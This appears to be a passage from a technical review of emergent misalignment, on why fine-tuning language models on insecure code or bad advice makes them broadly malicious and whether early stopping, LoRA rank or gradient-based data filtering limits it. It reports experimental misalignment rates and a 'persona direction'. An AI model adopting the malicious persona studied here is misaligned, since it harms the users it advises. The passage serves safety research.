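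Over a long run, the two losses differ more. With squared error the residual can reach zero, and the outside change then stops at a definite value. With a log loss the residual never reaches zero, so the weights of a linear classifier that can label every training example correctly keep growing. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that they grow as

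$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t)$$

where t counts steps of a fixed size. An example's margin is its logit in the correct direction, and ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Among all weight vectors of the same length, one in this direction makes the smallest margin as large as possible. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The result extends to problems with more than two classes.

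In the proof, an example's error shrinks exponentially with its margin, so late in training only the examples with the smallest margins contribute to the gradient, and they determine the final direction. Convergence to that direction is very slow. The loss falls as 1/t, but the distance from the maximum-margin direction falls only as 1/log t. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that this slowness comes partly from the fixed step size. For an exponential loss, steps that grow as the gradient shrinks improve the rate to log t/√t.

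For an outside prompt x, the theorem implies that the logit eventually moves by about (ŵ·x) log t. If ŵ·x is positive, the linear model will eventually give the bad answer almost every time, however unlikely that answer was under the original model. The outside change is therefore unbounded under log loss, whereas squared error limits it. The ratio of outside to in-domain change can also shift during training, because the first steps reflect all the training examples and the last steps reflect only the hardest.

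A finite stopping time is therefore more important with a log loss. In Wu and colleagues' study of logistic regression, the well-stopped classifier is also calibrated, so with enough data, events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. They also proved that, for one class of problems, any classifier that fits every training label needs exponentially many examples to come close to the lowest possible error rate, while an early-stopped classifier needs only polynomially many.

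Two conditions limit how far this result applies to narrow fine-tuning. The stopping time in the theorem depends on the true weights, which a developer doesn't know. The advantage of early stopping also requires noisy labels, as it does with squared error, and the insecure-code data don't have noisy labels.

### Late misbehaviour without a second phase

**Example C**, also only an illustration, combines the constant overlap of Example A with a log loss. The logit of the bad answer starts at −1 on training prompts and −4 on outside prompts, as if the original model were less likely to give harmful advice than to write careless code. Training adds m to the first logit and 0.3m to the second. The last two columns give the time or number of steps needed to reach each value of m, relative to m = 4.

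| m | Trained behaviour, in domain | Misbehaviour, outside | Time with gradient flow | Steps with sign descent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 27% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 95% | 6% | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 17% | 47 | 2 |
| 12 | over 99.99% | 40% | 2,500 | 3 |

The outside logit rose at 0.3 times the rate of the in-domain logit throughout the run. The model began to misbehave outside the domain long after it had mastered the task only because the outside logit started lower and rose less. Someone who tested only the behaviour of the saved checkpoints would see this delay and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the run had two phases or that the trait lay in a slow direction. A delay between task and trait is therefore weak evidence for the third premise of the argument, that the two lie in directions of different speed.

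Early stopping still helps in Example C, since 6% is much better than 40%. But the checkpoint at m = 4 differs more from the original model than its behaviour suggests, because the odds of a bad answer on an outside prompt have more than tripled. If an added instruction raises the outside logit by 2.4, this checkpoint will misbehave 40% of the time, compared with 17% for the original model given the same instruction. The conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found could arise this way.

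The example also fits a pattern in real training runs. Once m is large, the in-domain loss is about exp(1 − m), so the outside logit rises linearly as the logarithm of the loss falls. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment rose as the training loss fell, and that the relationship was roughly logarithmic in most cases, though in some the loss dropped quickly and levelled off. Other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

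How long the safe window lasts depends heavily on the optimizer. Under gradient flow, m grows at a rate proportional to the remaining error, 1/(1 + exp(m − 1)). In suitable units, the time to reach m is m + exp(m − 1) − exp(−1), which is about 24 for m = 4 and about 60,000 for m = 12. Few developers would train about 2,500 times as long by accident.

Sign descent adds the same amount to m at every step, so reaching m = 12 takes three times as many steps as reaching m = 4. If one pass of 43 steps, the length in Schreiber and Goldstein's coding runs, brought a model to m = 4, three passes at a constant learning rate would bring it to m = 12.

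Idealised sign descent roughly approximates Adam, which divides its updates by the recent size of the gradients, so its steps stay about as large when the gradients shrink. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam approaches the maximum-margin solution in which the weight vector is measured by its largest entry, instead of by its Euclidean length as in gradient descent. Adam does so in polynomial time if the learning rate falls more slowly than 1/t, whereas plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate takes exponential time to approach its own solution.

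In practice, Adam also adds a small constant ε to the divisor, with a default of 10⁻⁸ in PyTorch. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) showed that Adam's steps resemble sign descent while the gradients are large compared with ε, and ordinary gradient descent once they are small. At m = 12 in Example C, the remaining error is about 0.00002, still far above ε. The gradient of a single weight in a large language model can be much smaller, so some weights may stop taking sign-like steps earlier.

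Batch size also complicates the comparison, because Fan and Szepesvári analysed Adam with the whole dataset in every step. According to *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025), Adam with one example per step can reach the same solution as plain gradient descent on some datasets, while sign descent with momentum has the same implicit bias at any batch size. Real runs also usually lower the learning rate towards zero, which limits how far m can grow. For a language model, the factor could be anywhere from 3 to 2,500, but it is probably much nearer to 3 while Adam's steps are sign-like.

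The optimizer also affects the overlap. Sign descent moves the weights on both features in Example A by equal amounts, so the ratio of outside to in-domain change becomes a/(a + b). Compared with gradient descent, this raises the ratio from 0.2 to 0.33 when a = 1 and b = 2, and lowers it from 0.8 to 0.67 when a = 2 and b = 1. Weak shared features therefore spread a change further under sign descent, which could make Adam worse at keeping a change inside its domain when the overlap is small.

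### Gradient overlap between insecure code and harmful answers

All three examples assume some overlap between training prompts and outside prompts. Comparing gradients measures this overlap directly. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) did this for the insecure-code data in *Follow the Gradient*, using compressed gradients from the last four transformer blocks (the repeated layers of the network). They collected the harmful answers that a Qwen model and a Mistral model, both already misaligned through insecure code, gave to questions unrelated to programming. They then scored each of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by the average similarity between its gradient and the gradients of those answers.

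A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 60.4% of the time in the Qwen model and 86.5% of the time in the Mistral model, where chance is 50%. So training on insecure code and training on harmful advice push these models in partly the same direction, although the texts have little in common. However, the overlap was weak in Qwen, and Reddy and colleagues measured it in models that were already misaligned. The kernel formula uses the overlap at the start of fine-tuning, and fine-tuning may have created some of the overlap they found.

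Their other experiment doesn't have this problem. They used an ordinary Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights to score all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning dataset, by how similar their gradients were to those of unsafe answers. They removed the highest-scoring 20% and trained other models on the rest. Then they attacked these models with harmful requests followed by a string of tokens optimised to make the model comply.

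| Model | Attacks that succeeded, full data | After removal by an AI judge | After removal by gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The judge, a larger Qwen model, rated how safe each example's content was, and removing the worst-rated 20% had almost no effect. The gradients revealed harmful influence that was not visible in the text. This is causal evidence that gradient overlap affects behaviour outside the training data, but the models were small and the evidence concerns resistance to attacks, not emergent misalignment.

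### Which prompts change most

If overlap drives off-domain change, the model's answers should change most on prompts that the original model represents similarly to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this on 822 real user prompts that a malicious assistant could answer harmfully. They recorded each prompt's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes the text) in the model before fine-tuning, and measured their distance from the average activations of the training prompts. GPT-5.4 then rated the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 100.

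Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer averaged −0.73, so closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers. For the original models it averaged −0.07. Distance predicts the answer to a single prompt less well than −0.73 suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer, though many other layers showed the same trend. For the datasets of bad medical, financial and sports advice, open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the training data, and open-endedness might itself invite harmful answers. But the correlation also held for insecure code, where open-ended prompts did not tend to be closer.

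Format contributes to the overlap. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as Python functions that return the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as conversational tips. The misalignment rate was 52.5% lower on average when the same content was in code format rather than written as advice. In the terms of Example A, a is smaller for the code format because it has less in common with the conversational evaluation questions. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Models trained to be harmful tutors in one subject remained strongly misaligned as tutors in other subjects, but switching from tutoring to another task, such as critique, sharply reduced the transfer even between similar subjects. A dataset on a single subject can therefore affect behaviour in many subjects when the task stays the same.

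Another result from Li and colleagues is evidence against treating the broad trait as one fixed direction. They extracted a "misalignment direction" from the activations of each fine-tuned model. In an Olmo model, the cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04, or almost perpendicular, between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. If each dataset produces the trait along its own direction, a developer can't measure how fast the trait grows in one run and assume it will grow at the same speed in a run on different data.

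Distance from the training data also barely predicts the effect of small changes in wording. Li and colleagues appended one or a few random tokens to Betley's eight questions, and the harmfulness of the answers varied by 52 to 74 points between versions of the same question. The correlations with distance were about −0.1. A direction fitted to the harmfulness scores on other prompts predicted the differences better, with correlations from 0.53 to 0.75. This would be expected if distance is only a crude substitute for the kernel, which depends on gradients throughout the network rather than a single cosine at one layer.

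Zhang and colleagues recorded activations on training and evaluation prompts, without the answers, before and after fine-tuning. They extracted up to 128 main directions from the shifts on the training prompts and used them to reconstruct the shift on each evaluation prompt. At the last token of the prompt, the reconstructed and true shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9. Activations on prompts outside the training domain had therefore shifted largely within the same space as activations on prompts inside it.

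Zhang and colleagues then tested whether overlap before fine-tuning predicts how well the later shift can be reconstructed. For each evaluation prompt, they computed the fraction of its original activation that lay in the main directions of the training prompts. Prompts with higher overlap had better reconstructions, along a curve that levelled off. At the last token, the curve explained 84% of the variance at layer 32 but only 26% at layer 64, the final layer. With random directions instead of those from the training prompts, it explained less than 5%. When they averaged over all the tokens of a prompt, the figures for the training directions fell to 25% at layer 32 and 18% at layer 64.

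This broadly supports the kernel picture, since the more a prompt shares with the training data, the more similarly its activations shift. But the measurements cover only Qwen models fine-tuned with LoRA, one layer at a time, and a similar shift in activations need not mean similarly harmful answers. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues used a prompt's activations before fine-tuning to predict 20% to 50% of the variance in how aligned the answers were afterwards.

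### What the shared features might be

In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) look for the cause in how networks store features. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. If two feature directions have a cosine of 0.2, strengthening one by 1 unit also adds 0.2 units along the other. According to Zhang and colleagues, Minegishi and Furuta's group compared training data, including the answers, with a harmful direction inside the model, and confirmed that a shared geometry pushes the model's output towards that direction. On this account, the features for insecure code and for malice can strengthen together just because they lie close together in the network, even if they mean different things.

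A simpler candidate is the chat template, the fixed markers that show the model where the user's turn ends and its own begins. Every prompt to an assistant contains them, so they contribute to a in Example A whatever the topic. A model that learns to write bad code after the marker that opens its turn could partly be learning to behave badly after that marker. Zhang and colleagues found a strong relation at the last token of the prompt, and a considerably weaker one when they averaged over the whole prompt. This fits the idea, since the last token lies at or near the boundary between the turns.

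The template can't be the whole explanation. A given chat model uses the same template for every prompt, so the template could cause a uniform shift but not the large differences between prompts that Li and colleagues measured. Their rewritten datasets also kept separate user and assistant turns, yet the change from advice to code roughly halved the misalignment. A direct test would be to fine-tune a model with one template and prompt it with another. If the template accounts for much of the change, misalignment should drop when the templates differ, even at a late checkpoint.

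## Whether neural networks learn the task or the broad trait first

The third premise of the argument for early stopping is that the task lies in fast directions and the broad trait in slow ones. The kernel formulas work equally well with the order reversed, so the premise needs other evidence. Research on what networks learn first has mostly found that they start with patterns that are strong, simple or common to many examples, and a broad trait may well be all three.

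### Strong patterns come first, in steps

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how a deep linear network trains. This is a stack of weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them, so it can compute only what a single matrix can, but it learns differently. Take two layers, and inputs that are uncorrelated and vary equally, so that every input direction has the same eigenvalue. The training data then split into modes, each of which links a pattern of inputs to a pattern of outputs with some strength s. If a and b are the sizes of the first-layer and second-layer weights for one mode, squared error gives

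$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \tau \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab)$$

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so a mode hardly moves while both are small and then rises quickly. If a and b start equal, the learned strength u = ab follows an S-shaped curve from its starting value u₀:

$$u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/u_0}$$

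A mode of strength s takes a time of about (τ/s) ln(s/ε) to grow from a small value ε to within ε of s, so a mode twice as strong takes roughly half as long.

With inputs like these, a one-layer network would learn every mode at the same relative speed. The second layer creates differences, and smaller starting weights make them sharper. Suppose one mode has strength 1 and another has strength 0.5:

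| Network | Weaker mode learned when the stronger reaches 95% |
| --- | --- |
| One layer | 95% |
| Two layers, u₀ = 0.001 | 22% |
| Two layers, u₀ = 0.000001 | 0.9% |

Here, a ratio of 2 between strengths gives a clear window in which to stop training, even though the same ratio between eigenvalues gave almost no protection in linear regression.

The formula is exact for a special class of starting weights and a good approximation for small random ones. Saxe's group also found similar curves in one nonlinear network, though they expected this to depend on the problem. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, proved that some nonlinear two-layer networks also learn in steps. They rate a function by its leap, which is roughly the largest number of new input variables the network must learn at once. For inputs of ±1, x₁ + x₁x₂ has leap 1, because the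 network can learn x₁ and build on it, while x₁x₂x₃ on its own has leap 3. They conjecture that training time grows roughly as d to the power of the leap (or d² if the leap is smaller than 2), where d is the number of input variables. With 100 variables, a leap of 3 would take about 100 times as long as a leap of 2.

Broad distinctions tend to be the strong modes. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), the same three researchers trained a network to predict the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. It separated animals from plants before it separated birds from fish. Midway through training, it predicted more and more strongly that a salmon can fly, because it still grouped the salmon with the canary. Further training removed the mistake. The researchers proved that a one-layer network never makes such mistakes.

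Stopping that network midway would have preserved an error that longer training corrects. The correction also depends on the training data including a salmon that doesn't fly. A dataset of only bad medical advice has no equivalent example, such as a cooking question with a sensible answer, so training on it for longer wouldn't correct the model.

Small starting weights describe fine-tuning poorly, because pretraining has already built many features. The two equations can also model this case. Suppose the trait has strength 0.5 and the model already represents it (a = 1) but doesn't yet act on it (b = 0), while the task has strength 1 and starts from u₀ = 0.001. The trait is half learned at t = 0.66τ and the task at t = 3.45τ, by which time the trait is more than 95% learned. In this example, the weaker mode is learned first because the model already represents it. However, the numbers are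 invented, and the model may also represent the task in advance, since insecure code is common on the internet.

### Simple functions come first

Other work orders functions by simplicity instead of strength. A function's frequency is how rapidly its output changes with its input, and spectral bias is the tendency of networks to fit low frequencies first. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues trained a six-layer network on a sum of ten sine waves. The network fitted the lowest-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times their amplitude. For functions of one variable, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) finds that the time needed to fit a function grows as the square of its frequency, so a wave of frequency 10 takes about 100 times as long as one of frequency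 1.

Spectral bias fits the kernel account. In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019), Cao, Fang and colleagues proved that when inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, smoother patterns have larger eigenvalues in the neural tangent kernel, so the network learns them faster. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) likens the effect to a norm penalty that favours smooth functions, although the bias depends on the network's activation function. Fridovich-Keil's *Spectral Bias in Practice* (2021) reports the bias in practical image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

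Frequency is only one measure of simplicity. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Kalimeris, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) compared a deep image classifier during training with shallower versions of it. They conjectured that a simple classifier at first accounts for all of the deep one's information about the labels, and that the deep one later gains more information while retaining what it had. In their experiments, the part that the simple classifiers explained stayed flat late in training. But they could not identify the right measure of complexity, and thought it might depend on the data, the architecture and the starting weights. In fine-tuning, the starting weights are those of the pretrained model, so "simple" may mean something like "easy to express with features the model already has".

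These findings help explain why early stopping protects against wrong labels. In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (2019), Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak assumed that a constant fraction of the training labels is wrong. They proved that, for a certain kind of dataset, the first steps of gradient descent fit only the correct labels. To fit the wrong ones, the weights have to move far from their starting values, which takes many more steps.

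Early stopping protects against errors in the training data only if the errors have no simple pattern. Rahaman et al. showed this on images of handwritten digits by adding a wave to the training targets. When the wave had a high frequency, making it larger barely affected the best validation score, because the network learned the true labels before it learned the wave. A low-frequency wave harmed the score because the network learned it early, along with the labels. Early stopping should therefore help when a few wrong answers are scattered through good medical advice. It should help less when every answer is wrong in the same way, because that error is a low-frequency pattern, which the network would learn early.

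Most of this work concerns plain gradient descent, and Adam may behave differently. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a classification problem in which one input feature gives a simple, fairly good answer and a second feature improves it. They proved that gradient descent ends up using only the first, while sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, uses both. Adam also did better than SGD on six benchmarks where a simple but misleading feature accompanies the right one. The proofs cover where training ends and not the order in which features are learned, but they suggest that Adam could pick up a condition such as "only on medical questions" more readily than gradient descent, if learning it improves the fit to the training data.

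### The trait may be the simpler function

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn the rule "give bad advice" or the rule "give bad advice if the question is medical". The first rule is constant across prompts, which is the lowest frequency a function can have. The second also requires the model to detect whether a question is medical. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) describes a similar early stage of learning, in which the learner gives the best constant answer.

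If the dataset contains only medical questions, both rules fit it equally well, so learning the condition never lowers the loss. If the dataset also contains ordinary questions with good answers, learning the condition lowers the loss, but a network that learns simple functions first will probably learn the unconditional rule before the conditional one. Early stopping would then leave the network with the broad trait but without the condition that would confine it. The outside behaviour in the previous section followed this course, rising to 0.35 and then falling back to 0.02.

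One weakness of the argument is that it treats the trait as a single simple thing. Giving bad advice on every subject could require learning what bad advice looks like in each one. Writing insecure code might require only a few habits, such as pasting user input straight into a database query. A model without an existing concept of malice would probably learn those habits more easily than the broad trait. Premise 3 is most plausible for tasks of this kind.

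There is evidence that language models learn the broad rule more easily. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) addressed the question. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) summarises the finding similarly, describing broad misalignment as the more stable solution, with lower loss. This compares two possible end points of training, not two moments in a run. But gradient descent follows the steepest fall in loss, so it is likely to move first towards the solution that lowers the loss more efficiently.

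Zhang's group looked for a way round this by varying the learning-rate schedule. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, with rates that fell smoothly, restarted or cycled up and down. Then they looked for pairs of runs where one had both lower training loss and better alignment than the other. The largest gap between such runs was small and kept shrinking as they added evaluation questions, so it was probably mostly noise. For this dataset, alignment seems to depend on how far the loss has fallen and very little on the schedule, so reaching the same loss more gently is unlikely to prevent the trait.

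### What pretraining makes cheap to change

If simplicity depends on the features a model already has, a theory of fine-tuning has to include pretraining. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, built one for diagonal linear networks, in which each input feature has its own pair of first-layer and second-layer weights, multiplied together. They train the network on one task until its error is zero, reset the second layer to a small constant γ, and train it on another task until the error is zero again. Of all the solutions that fit the second task, they proved, gradient flow finds the one with the lowest total cost. For a small coefficient z on feature d, the cost is about

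$$\frac{z^2}{2\sqrt{k_d}}$$

where √k_d increases with the size of the coefficient β_d that the feature had after pretraining. For some starting weights, the total cost is proportional to the sum of z²/|β_d|, which makes the features that pretraining used most the cheapest to use again.

Suppose two features always occur together in the fine-tuning data, with pretrained coefficients of 4 and 1, and the task needs their new coefficients to add up to 1. The solution with the lowest penalty assigns 0.8 to the first and 0.2 to the second. If the first is a general disposition and the second is specific to medicine, a prompt with only the first feature produces 80% of the change seen on medical questions. If pretraining did not affect the penalty, it would produce 50%.

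The theorem describes only the end of training, but the same model implies that some features are learned before others, at least early in the run. While the second-layer weights are small, a feature's coefficient changes at a rate proportional to the square of its first-layer weight, which pretraining has left large for the features it used. During this period, the features the theorem favours are also the ones learned fastest. Language models are pretrained on an enormous amount of fiction, argument and abuse written by or about malicious people, so a general feature for malice could easily be stronger than one for malice about car maintenance only.

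Other starting weights produce different biases. Anguita's group describe four regimes, and in two of them the bias doesn't depend on pretraining. They also found that a network can't fully favour both pretrained features and solutions with few features at the same time. In an image classifier that they pretrained on 98 classes and fine-tuned on two more, changing the scale of the weights affected accuracy roughly as their theory predicted. Nobody knows which regime describes a large language model, where developers normally keep the pretrained output layer instead of resetting it.

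### LoRA rank and full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt's experiments provide the most direct evidence on which of these accounts fits a language model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on Betley's 6,000 insecure-code examples for one pass of 750 steps, then asked the resulting models each of Betley's eight questions 100 times. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent, and the misalignment rate is a share of all answers, including incoherent ones.

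With LoRA, a higher rank led to less broad misalignment. These figures come from the instruct model (the version trained as an assistant), with one run per rank at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵:

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, prose answers | Insecure code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

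Models fine-tuned on code often answer ordinary questions in code, which could hide misalignment, so the table has a separate column for prose answers. Misalignment falls in that column too. The rise in insecure code is noisier, and it disappears by another measure. Of the coherent code each model wrote, 10.3% was insecure for the rank-1 model and 10.2% for the rank-64 model. The rank-64 model did reach a lower training loss, so by that measure it fitted the examples better.

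Full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, hardly produced the trait. Over four random seeds and 3,200 answers per method, 3.4% of the instruct model's answers were misaligned after rank-32 LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. For the base model, which was not trained as an assistant, the rates were 1.8% and 0.1%. The difference remained when Drake and Eberstadt used the same training script and learning rate for both methods.

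Bad medical advice gave a different result. It made the model broadly misaligned under both methods, in one run per cell:

| Data | LoRA, base | LoRA, instruct | Full, base | Full, instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 28.5% | 25.1% | 21.3% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The explicit harmfulness of the data does not explain the difference. Under full fine-tuning, models gave misaligned answers 13.9% of the time after training on risky financial advice and 6.4% of the time after training on extreme-sports advice, although both datasets scored higher than the medical advice in an independent rating of explicit harmfulness.

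The rank results are also indirect evidence about early stopping. In the deep linear model, a network whose middle layer is too narrow for all the modes learns only the strongest ones. A wide network also learns only those modes if training stops between two steps. Low rank and short training therefore have similar effects in that model, and in Qwen2.5-32B low rank produced more of the trait. The analogy is loose because LoRA limits the rank of each matrix separately, and a large model has hundreds of matrices.

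The learning rate complicates this picture. Drake and Eberstadt had predicted that rank 1 would produce more misalignment than rank 64 at every learning rate, and at the lowest one the prediction failed. Here are the six runs in order of final training loss:

| Rank | Learning rate | Final loss | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, prose answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.254 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
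| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.198 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.179 | 3.8% | 19.6% |
| 64 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.155 | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| 64 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.145 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 64 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.142 | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The first run learned nothing and wrote no code. Across the later runs, misalignment in prose peaked and then fell as the models fit the data better. Drake and Eberstadt therefore interpret the rank results as an effect of dose, meaning how far the adapter has trained, rather than of rank alone. If a single run passed through the same stages, the model would learn the broad trait first and the narrow skill would later replace it, so a developer who stopped early could save the model when it was most misaligned.

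That reading goes beyond the evidence. The six results are end points of separate runs, with one seed each, rather than checkpoints from a single run. Loss can't be the whole explanation, since full fine-tuning ended at a loss of 0.20 to 0.22, no lower than at rank 1, without producing the trait. Zhang's group found that misalignment rose as the loss fell, but their example curve comes from risky financial advice. Perhaps the later decline occurs only with data like insecure code, for which the model can find a narrow solution.

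### The trait as a shortcut

Drake and Eberstadt explain their results by treating the trait as a shortcut. They identified a "persona direction" in the model by subtracting its average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. The base model already contains this direction to some extent, since a classifier built on it there ranked a misaligned answer above an aligned one about 89% of the time. Adding the direction to the activations of a model that had not had the same fine-tuning made 2.8% of its answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

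On their account, a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code. Training strengthens a malicious persona instead, which takes less capacity and still lowers the loss, because a malicious character would write insecure code among other things. With more capacity, the model can build the separate mechanism, and strengthening the persona no longer helps to lower the loss. Bad medical advice is so close to general misalignment that learning to give it makes the model broadly misaligned at any capacity.

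They tested this by measuring how the training loss changes when the activations move along the persona direction. Before fine-tuning, the slope on insecure code was −0.52, so moving towards the persona lowered the loss. After full fine-tuning it was about −0.004, so moving towards the persona had almost no effect. Ranking the four harmful datasets by the size of their slopes after full fine-tuning gave the same order as ranking them by their rates of broad misalignment.

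But the starting slope on secure code was −0.37, so most of the benefit of moving along this direction is not specific to insecure code and may come from something that training on either code dataset rewards. LoRA's weight changes lay along the persona direction 3.7 times as much as expected by chance on insecure code, and 1.7 times as much on secure code. This concentration did not appear, however, when Drake and Eberstadt built a persona direction independently, from a model prompted to act evil. Their direct measure of each dataset's distance from general misalignment also barely differs between medical advice and code.

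The account must also explain why GPT-4o became misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that code may lie closer to general misalignment in that model, or that OpenAI may not have trained all the weights. Both explanations are hard to check from outside OpenAI. In smaller Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code produced at most about 2% misaligned answers at every rank, so the shortcut also seems to depend on the model.

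Where the account is right, a low-rank adapter learns the task by way of the trait, so stopping early cannot yield a model that has learned the task alone. Training on bad medical advice also teaches the trait along with the task. Only full fine-tuning on insecure code separates the two, but the finished model in that case has almost none of the trait, so early stopping has little to prevent.

### A full fine-tuning run over time

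To find out whether full fine-tuning acquires the trait and later loses it, Drake and Eberstadt tested eight checkpoints from one run on insecure code, and the same steps of a run on secure code. A judge also scored the security of the code the models wrote, with higher scores for safer code. Six of the eight are shown here:

| Step | Misaligned, insecure run | Misaligned, secure run | Security score, insecure run | Security score, secure run |
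| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 0.75% | 0.88% | 77.0 | 73.1 |
| 20 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 43.4 | 50.9 |
| 67 | 0.38% | 0.12% | 42.4 | 57.0 |
| 123 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 37.3 | 41.4 |
| 410 | 0.12% | 0.38% | 28.4 | 41.9 |
| 750 | 0.12% | 0.00% | 32.0 | 37.2 |

Broad misalignment was at most 0.75% at every checkpoint of the insecure run, and the secure run had similarly low rates, so there was no early peak for later training to remove. The checkpoint at step 11 is especially informative because the model still answered mostly in prose, so code answers could have masked little misalignment. By the end, 702 of its 800 answers were in code, and only 87 were coherent prose that could be judged. In a related coding model, instructions to reason step by step raised the share of prose answers to about 90%, and at most 1.8% of those were misaligned.

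The evidence that the model learned the narrow skill is weaker than the evidence that it did not learn the broad trait. By the final step, 10.8% of the insecure run's output counted as insecure code, against 9.7% for the secure run, and the security scores differed by only five points. A later comparison over three seeds found a clearer gap, with 19.5% of the coherent code insecure against 13.7% for the control. Full fine-tuning taught the model to write only somewhat less secure code, so the run is a modest example of a task learned without the trait. The run also had only one seed, and two gentler full fine-tuning recipes gave 7 and 6 misaligned answers out of 800, against 1 and 2 for their controls, so there may be a small effect on misalignment at low learning rates.

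Drake and Eberstadt did not publish a matching series of checkpoints for LoRA, the method that did produce the trait, so their results do not show whether a LoRA run learns the task or the trait first.

### How to find the order in a given model

The rate of misaligned answers can lag far behind the change in the model, as in Example C, so it is a poor measure of when the trait emerges. A better measure is the log-odds of a fixed harmful answer against a fixed good one on prompts from outside the training domain. The same measurement on held-out prompts from the training domain tracks the task. Plotting the trait measure against the task measure across checkpoints, starting within the first few steps, would show which is learned first. A straight line would mean that trait and task grow in proportion, a curve that steepens late would support premise 3, and a curve that is steepest at the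 start would mean that the trait leads.

Subtracting the general effects of fine-tuning requires the same measurements on a harmless version of the data, such as secure code. Prompts just outside the domain would also help. For bad medical advice, these might be questions about nutrition or veterinary care. A model that had learned to give bad advice only on medical questions would give good advice on these, while a model with the broad trait would not.

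Testing whether the trait lies in slow directions, as kernel theory defines them, requires a separate calculation of the kernel matrix's eigendirections at the start of fine-tuning and how strongly each one carries over to prompts outside the training data. Reddy's group computed compressed gradients for 12,000 code examples, which suggests that this is feasible. Repeating the calculation partway through the run would show whether the model still learns along each direction at the same speed.

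Any of these measurements would need several seeds, and comparisons at both equal training loss and equal steps. In Drake and Eberstadt's rank-32 runs on the instruct model, 5.5% of answers were misaligned with one seed and 0.12% with another, on identical data.

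## What experiments on intermediate checkpoints have found

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest test of whether models learn the task before the unwanted trait. They fine-tuned 12 open models and GPT-4o on insecure code and tested the open models' checkpoints. Most of the runs that ended in misalignment had a checkpoint that had learned nearly all of the task and showed no detectable misalignment. How much protection stopping at such a checkpoint gives depends on how sensitive the misalignment test is and which behaviour it measures.

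### Insecure code on twelve open models

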